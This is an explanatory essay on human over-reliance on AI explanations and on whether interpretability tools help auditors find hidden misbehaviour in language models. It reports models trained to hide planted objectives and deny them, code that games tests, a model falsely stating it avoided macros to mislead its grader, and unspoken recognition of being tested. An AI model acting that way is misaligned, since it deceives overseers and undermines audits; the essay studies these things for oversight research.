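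Explanations that help with one task may fail with another. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Julien Colin, Thomas Fel and colleagues had 1,150 people study examples of an image classifier's decisions and then predict its answers on new images. Some saw heatmaps of the regions that most influenced each decision. The heatmaps helped when the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, and when it identified types of leaf from details that laypeople wouldn't know to look for. They didn't help when the classifier had to choose between two similar categories from a large collection of everyday photographs.

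A heatmap shows which parts of an input a model used, while a description of an activation can show how the model interpreted them. Such descriptions might therefore help people judge a model when heatmaps don't, but Colin and colleagues' results show that researchers would have to test this on each kind of task.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses occurred mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference. Their analysis covers AI assistance in general, so it is only limited evidence about internal readings. But it does show that AI can help a person without making the combination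 better than either partner alone. A tool could improve Ana's decisions, but if the agent alone still made fewer mistakes, the company would be better off letting the agent decide.

### Does a model's own account help people predict it?

A language model can also explain itself in ordinary sentences. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict what the model will do. The study used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each of the 28 student volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed version. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

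With explanations, people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. To judge whether this gain could be chance, we can treat the 700 predictions in each phase as independent. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) = 0.026

The gain of 2 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +7 points, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit or slight harm.

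This calculation is only approximate. Both phases used the same questions, which can make a small gain more convincing. Based on the results for each question type, people made 15 more correct predictions in the second phase, which would be statistically significant if fewer than about 60 of the 700 predictions had changed between phases. But the evidence is weakened because the predictions were not fully independent: each person made many of them, and each original question had seven changed versions. Practice could also explain part of the gain, since no group repeated the task without explanations. Confidence rose far more than the accuracy figures could justify.

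Accuracy depended much more on the type of question than on the explanation. When the change to a question was a single swapped word, such as "some" for "all", people were right more than 80% of the time both with and without explanations. They did worst when the change altered an assumption, as in "If there were no king of France but a president instead". On those questions they were right only 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Overseers often need to ask this kind of what-if question.

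The participants' comments suggest why explanations sometimes helped. When GPT-4's explanation stated a rule that also covered the changed question, people could apply the rule. But an explanation could be persuasive without being relevant. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a plausible detail that could lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

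Language models that took the test in place of people appeared to benefit much more from the explanations, which raised average accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. When the weaker model read GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, it attempted many more questions, but its accuracy on those questions barely changed. So most of its apparent gain came from answering more often. Its yes-or-no predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time. A study with only AI judges would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people.

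These explanations came from GPT-4's written output, not from its activations. An NLA's explanations might help more if they included something missing from the model's own account. But they are also fluent prose, so even false ones could make people more confident.

### When auditors agree with the AI

Over-reliance can also affect people whose job is to find faults. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, for example by giving dangerous advice or inventing product details. Each student worked for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it. One AI helper suggested attacks, another identified possible failures, and a third drafted the report. The helpers read only the scenarios and the conversations, not the chatbot's internal states.

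With this help, the average success rate of the students' attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better, six did worse, and 35 had no successful attacks with or without it. The students also tried a wider range of strategies. Even the attacks they wrote themselves succeeded more often when help was available (12.9%) than when it wasn't (4.4%), perhaps because they had learned from the suggestions. But six students said the suggestions narrowed their thinking.

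The students relied heavily on the AI's judgments. The second helper reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students chose the same category of failure in 264 of those 275 (96%) and the same severity rating in 81%. They had a draft available for 160 reports and submitted it unchanged for 150 of them. One student who used the drafts admitted that he "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

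Agreement alone doesn't prove over-reliance, since the AI helper may often have been right. But Park and colleagues counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful, so at least 224 of the 275 reported failures must have come from attacks they did not count as successes. The two counts may use different standards, because a chatbot can make a minor mistake without falling for the attack. Even so, the gap suggests that the helper reported too many failures, as some students complained, and that the students usually kept its labels anyway. Measuring over-reliance directly would require other auditors to judge the same exchanges without seeing the helper's verdicts.

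Students also rated more exchanges as high or critical risk when they had help (43%) than when they didn't (14%). Some of this difference may come from more attacks succeeding, but successful attacks made up only 16% of the exchanges with help.

The study suggests that AI help is safer when it gives people something to try than when it gives them something to approve. Trying a suggested attack on the chatbot shows whether it works, so a bad suggestion does little harm. A verdict goes untested unless the auditor checks it herself. A tool that reports "the model knows it is being evaluated" would be much like the helper that identified failures, except that she can't check the statement against the conversation. She could instead treat the statement as a suggestion and design an experiment to test it.

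### Can designers reduce over-reliance?

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the model's. In the third apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people estimate every price before telling them there would be a model. The participants then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's large mistakes than people who didn't.

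The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first estimates $800,000, the model predicts $1.2 million, and she settles on $1 million, the weight she gave the model's prediction is 200,000 / 400,000 = 0.5. The average weight people gave the prediction did not differ significantly between those who saw the two-feature model's internal weights and those who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. It also didn't matter whether the researchers attributed the predictions to a model or to a human expert.

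Committing to an estimate first may have helped because people looked at each apartment before the weights could distract them. But the researchers also changed what people saw on the screen while making their final estimate. In the earlier experiments they saw their guess of the model's prediction, and in the third they saw their own first estimate. Comparing the experiments can't show which change mattered.

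In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ways of presenting an AI's advice. Depending on the version of the system, people had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing advice and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chose a tool by its users' ratings could easily choose one that encourages over-reliance.

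A second remedy is to draw attention to unusual cases. In the fourth apartment experiment, with 800 people, some saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the model's weights, once again, stayed closer to its mistakes than those who didn't. People who got the warning made better estimates, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. But the researchers had picked the unusual apartments themselves. A real system would have to detect them automatically, and would miss some and raise false alarms about others.

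Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them. This would suit Ana, who could look at the invoice first and open the explanation only if something puzzled her. But she might never open the one that mentioned the changed account number, so a serious warning would still have to appear without her asking.

Another approach is to show where explanations disagree. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays a model's rules beside several estimates of which inputs mattered. Three specialists found this useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, although that is only their opinion. Ana's screen could show a probe's reading beside an NLA's sentence and mark any conflict. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both could make the same mistake.

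All of these remedies can take time or lead people to reject good advice. Participants in the first apartment experiments already changed ordinary predictions they should have left alone. If Ana had to write down her own decision on all 200 invoices, she would have less than 72 seconds to examine each one. Her company might require written decisions only for invoices with large payments or new bank details.

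### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output correctly, disregard it and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of what the Act calls *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on the output.

The article does not require providers to explain a model's internal states, or to show by experiment that their explanations improve decisions. Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The warnings that helped in the apartment experiment pointed to particular cases, not to a general tendency.

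These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that pays suppliers probably belongs to neither group, so Ana's company would have to decide for itself whether to protect her from automation bias.

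## Do these tools help investigators find hidden misbehaviour?

Ana judges one recommendation at a time, but an auditor often has to find out whether a model misbehaves at all, without knowing what to look for. To test whether readings of internal states help the auditor, researchers need a model with a fault that they know about but the auditor doesn't.

To test whether these tools help, researchers usually create the fault themselves. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to misbehave and conceal it, and another group investigates the model without knowing what the fault is. For example, the first group could train a copy of Ana's agent to approve every invoice from one supplier and to deny having favourites. If some investigators get a tool and others don't, the difference in their success is the tool's uplift.

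### Searching for a planted objective

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game with human players in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that sought high scores from reward models, which rate responses during training. They trained it on texts about a fictional University of Oxford paper that listed 52 things reward models supposedly prefer, ranging from the harmless, such as chocolate in recipes, to the harmful, such as avoiding advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

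Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective behind its odd habits. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model. Because the successful teams had the data as well as the weights, the game can't show how much the internal tools contributed.

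A team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer, so researchers replaced the people with AI agents. Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave agents SAEs for the same model. The agents succeeded when the SAE's own training data included the texts about the Oxford paper and failed when it didn't. So the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) could work without that data. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that didn't mention the paper. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different combinations of tools. To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented faults in reward models.

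| Training data the agents could search | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable benefit |
| All of it | Agents succeeded more often | No reliable benefit |
| Only the first stage, with the texts about the paper | No benefit, because searching already worked well | No reliable benefit |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then applied the NLA to the model's reply. The explanations described the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. The NLA helped agents recognise what the odd habits had in common, but it didn't help them find significantly more of these habits.

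Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search all the training data. This was apparently because the agents with all the data wrongly assumed that the fault came from the later stages, and mostly looked there.

The researchers also applied the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model biases, an advantage that auditors of an unfamiliar model would lack. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the reward models behind them. Because the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, its mention of the Oxford paper could have come from its own training rather than from the activation. This makes the explanation weaker evidence of what the model represented while writing the recipe, though it hardly matters to an auditor looking for a lead.

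### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One model is a narrow basis for comparing tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it, example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that described it, with two methods of training the model not to confess.

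The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was investigating and, in most runs, use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model counted the run as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. That made 11,648 runs, more than any group of human auditors could do.

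The most successful tools did not read internal states. They changed how the agent prompted the model:

- *Text completion* removes the chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text.
- *User sampling* has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- *Prefilling* supplies the first words of the model's reply.

Each tool came in a plain version and a scaffolded version, in which a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

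| Added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Plain versions of these three | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five tools that used internal states did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. On those models, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. That average includes honesty steering, which lowered success by 11 percentage points. The other four tools averaged about 51%, so some of them helped considerably. But scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the same models.

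The internal tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered agents' success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average. On the hardest models, which combined both kinds of training, nine of the 12 tools made agents less successful, and none raised success by more than 2.1 points.

Individual tools made a large difference to some searches. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI but showed it only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. Agents using ordinary chat discovered this scepticism in one of 16 runs. They discovered it in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle. Scaffolded text completion and prefilling, which don't use the model's internals, each succeeded in 15 runs, so internal access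 was useful but not necessary.

Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the internal tools helped agents discover this, but scaffolded user sampling did, because the model wrote messages in the voice of users who said they worked at Anthropic. Agents then compared the answers it gave to users from different companies and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

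### Evidence the agents failed to use

Several tools produced relevant evidence without making the agents more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. One cause was that agents left tools unused, as happened in two-thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available. The scaffolded version did better partly because it generated varied prompts automatically, so the agent didn't have to write good prompts and call the tool repeatedly.

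Some tools also misled agents. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to misbehaviour it didn't have, and agents then investigated these false confessions. Agents that read summaries of automated test conversations sent the model about a third as many test messages of their own. In half of these runs, they used the messages to test suspicions taken from the summaries.

Even when agents had relevant evidence, they didn't always form the right hypothesis. One model had learned to write code that returned the expected answers to a set of tests without solving the problem. An SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this behaviour.

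The benchmark therefore tests a tool and an agent together. A poor result can mean that the tool revealed nothing or that Haiku 4.5 missed what it revealed. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. The success rule is also generous, because an agent with ten guesses can include common faults, such as flattery, without much evidence.

### How planting a behaviour changes the result

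AuditBench's results varied greatly with the method used to plant the behaviour. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Andrzej Szablewski and colleagues found a similar dependence in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), where they planted the same harmless habits in a small model using up to seven methods.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined whether accidental damage explains part of this. Training a model for one behaviour can harm its other abilities. One altered model learned to answer only "yes" or "no" about whether to buy a car, and it gave no reasons when asked. Another repeated itself in ordinary conversation. An auditor can learn little by talking to such models, so a tool that examines their internal states may look more useful than it would on a model in normal use.

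Damage to a model can also make an internal tool look worse. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens revealed the planted habit more clearly in those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

Wang and colleagues planted medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had agents audit 163 versions of the model. The J-lens, a sparse autoencoder and honesty steering all helped agents find the racial bias, but honesty steering made their reports on an age bias worse. Without internal tools, agents did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79).

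The effect of damage wasn't consistent either. The J-lens revealed more in models with the racial bias if they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less in models with a gender bias if they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, so they don't show that repairing a model would change what a tool finds.

Researchers can at least limit the damage. Wang and colleagues recommend moving each altered weight part of the way back:

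new weight = (1 − q) × original weight + q × altered weight

Setting q to 0.8 keeps 80% of the change made by training, so a weight that went from 2 to 3 becomes 2.8. In one model with the age bias, this left the bias about as frequent as before and moved the model's medical accuracy back towards the original model's. When q was below about 0.6, the bias became too weak for a useful test. A game with a model adjusted this way would be a fairer test, but researchers would still have planted the fault.

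### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested the tools on odd behaviour that models had developed without anyone intending it. The team included researchers who had helped to develop activation oracles and NLAs. Their program, CHIVE, collects cases in four steps:

1. It runs a target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and saves 30 responses to each.
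2. An investigating model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge model checks how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function for generating random numbers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and 26 of Gemma's 30 responses wrongly described the result as lying between them. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code alone, only one response contained the error, which showed that the names had caused it.

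Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a test. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. True claims of such a change came from edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that had changed it by no more than 15. The false claims were plausible because the investigator had thought them worth testing.

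The test measures *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an explanation lets a reader predict a model's behaviour on changed inputs. For example, a reader might have to predict whether Ana's agent would still recommend payment if the invoice carried the old account number. Some predictors, the transcript-only baseline, saw only the conversation. Others could also consult one tool up to five times.

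Each score below is the chance that a predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one, using a set of 1,294 claims about Gemma. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

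No tool improved any predictor, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini significantly worse. To look for uplift, the researchers varied the number of consultations and tokens, restored the claims they had filtered out and repeated the test on Qwen3-8B. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the instructions for each tool, but none of these changes produced any uplift.

### What the explanations left out

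The predictors did use the tools. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to "the edit will make no difference". Its accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues then had a judge model search the NLA explanations for any direct statement that the edited detail caused the behaviour. It found one for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Applying the NLA to every token raised this to 1.2%. The explanations usually mentioned both the detail and the behaviour but not the connection between them.

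Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But the predictor could get most of the same information from the conversation, and adding the clues to its estimate improved the score by only 0.001.

In one case, the NLA explanations misled the predictor. A user asked about the goals that people set on Twitch, a streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The explanations described Gemma as listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the NLA, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

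The NLA did better when Gemma recommended building a chatbot with a model that can't generate text. The explanations contained no sign that Gemma represented this limitation. The predictor correctly inferred that reminding Gemma what a chatbot has to do wouldn't change the recommendation.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Anyone who can run the target model could try the edit themselves, so the test is a proxy for harder questions that no edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion affected an answer. The tools might do better on those questions. Some edits may also have effects that nobody could predict without trying them, so the highest achievable score is unknown. All three tools read activations, which may not contain causal information in a usable form. The researchers did not test attribution graphs, which are designed to trace influence.

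### Why did the tools help in one test and not the other?

Training a model narrowly on one behaviour leaves traces in its activations, even in unrelated conversations. An investigator can therefore look for whatever seems out of place. For instance, in a game where a model hides a secret word, she can list the concepts active at the start of its reply and pick one that the conversation never mentioned.

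This doesn't work for the random-number function, because nothing in the activations was out of place. The names "max" and "min" were visible in the prompt, but it was hard to work out that they mattered more than everything else in it.

The investigators also had different tasks. In an auditing game, a single odd word can help because the agent can question the model about it. In CHIVE, the predictor had to decide whether a specific hypothesis was true and couldn't experiment. The two results are compatible if current tools are better at suggesting where to look than at establishing causes.

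Karvonen and colleagues also doubt that investigators often need help coming up with hypotheses. They described the behaviour in four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies, left out the causes, and asked older Claude models for five possible explanations. For the model that answered English prompts in Russian, Opus 4.1 included the faulty training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. Across all four cases, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. Even so, auditors would do well to ask a language model for hypotheses before using an NLA.

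### What real audits have found

When a company examines a model before release, one of the harder questions is whether the model realises it is being tested, since it might then behave better than in normal use. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% compared with 12.5%). But it mentioned being tested without prompting much less often (2.3% compared with 11.0%). An overseer who read only these unprompted remarks would have concluded that Opus 4.6 recognised tests less often than Opus 4.5.

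In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The model did not blackmail him. In one transcript, its reasoning never mentioned being tested, but the NLA explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked readings of this kind with more realistic prompts and new steering experiments. They also went back to transcripts from the original audit, in which investigators had steered Opus 4.6 away from the idea that it was being tested. On the three tests where the model had shown noticeable awareness of being tested, both the NLA measure of that awareness and the model's own remarks about it declined as the steering got stronger.

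Across the whole blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model mentioned it in its responses. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and the NLA often found no sign of awareness even at tokens next to an explicit remark about testing, so auditors can't conclude from a negative reading that the model was unaware.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview raised the separate concern that the model was trying to deceive whatever graded its work. During training, it was told not to use macros, a kind of shortcut in code, but it used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The code showed the false statement but not the reason for it. According to the NLA explanations, the model was thinking about a grader and meant the line to mislead it.

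Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this up with the steering experiment in which Opus 4.6 gave even numbers because its instructions rewarded them. The experiment showed that an unspoken representation of a reward can affect an answer. It did not test why Mythos Preview wrote the false line, so the explanation of that model's motive has less support than the claim that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested.

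Anthropic has continued to use such interpretability tools. According to Karvonen and colleagues, its system card for Claude Mythos 5, the report published with the model in June 2026, describes using them to study unspoken test awareness, reasoning about graders and negative emotions. They note that Anthropic hedges most of these examples in its system cards because nobody can check them against a known answer.

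### A model that marks its own suspicions

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to try to supply known answers. The model learned to add the symbol § to a response whenever it recognised a test, but to keep both the symbol and its suspicions out of its written reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of responses normally and 94.3% when the instructions called the conversation an evaluation. When the instructions said it was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared in less than 1% of responses on every set of questions the researchers tried.

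They then tested whether probes, the J-lens and activation oracles could predict the symbol from activations before it. They built every tool from the original model, so none had learned what the symbol meant. The table uses the same measure as the CHIVE scores and shows results for the best version of each tool at the most informative token.

| Tool | Median over four sets of prompts | Set with the lowest score |
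|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.661 | 0.512 |
| J-lens | 0.717 | 0.516 |
| Activation oracle | 0.632 | 0.517 |

A score of 0.717 means the J-lens would rank the wrong response higher more than a quarter of the time. The score is probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of 22 versions after seeing the results. They conclude that none of the tools reliably detects unspoken test awareness.

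The symbol is an imperfect label, though. It appeared in nearly every response to exam-style questions but seldom in responses to harmful requests, although the original model had sometimes remarked that such requests looked like tests. If a tool correctly detected this suspicion when the symbol was missing, the experiment would count the detection as an error. The study also covered only one altered model and did not test NLAs.

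The result from Donnelly and colleagues doesn't refute the findings about Opus 4.6, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared groups of transcripts. A measure that is often wrong about a single response can still show that one group contains more awareness than another. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model recognised one particular test would need a measure that is reliable for single responses, which Donnelly and colleagues failed to find.

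### Can an agent stand in for a human investigator?

The investigators in all these tests were AI agents, except in the game with four teams. Nobody has run the same game with both people and agents, with and without a tool, so it isn't known how closely their results would match.

An agent's success with these tools could overstate how much they would help a person. In CHIVE, a predictor could read up to 160 NLA explanations before judging one claim. At 500 tokens each, that is about 60,000 words, which would take a person four hours to read at 250 words a minute. An NLA might help an agent that reads every explanation but be useless to an auditor who has time for only a few pages.

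An agent's failure could also understate how much these tools would help human auditors. People might try a tool that Haiku 4.5 ignored, or recognise the coding trick from the features it failed to interpret. But they might just as easily repeat its mistakes. The agents that pursued suspicions from a summary behaved much like the students who accepted an AI helper's verdicts on a shopping chatbot.

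Whether an explanation helps or hurts can depend on the reader's ability. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own odd behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models to help them make predictions. Weak readers improved, but strong ones did worse because they trusted specific predictions that were often wrong. Opus 4.8 already predicted well from the conversation alone. A person who predicts less well might benefit from a tool that didn't help Opus, or might be misled as Gemini was.

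Agents are still useful for deciding which tools to test with people, since they can repeat a search thousands of times. AuditBench makes tests with people more practical because its models are public and have 14 different behaviours. An auditor who knows about one behaviour can still investigate the other 13, using a tool for some and working without it for the rest.
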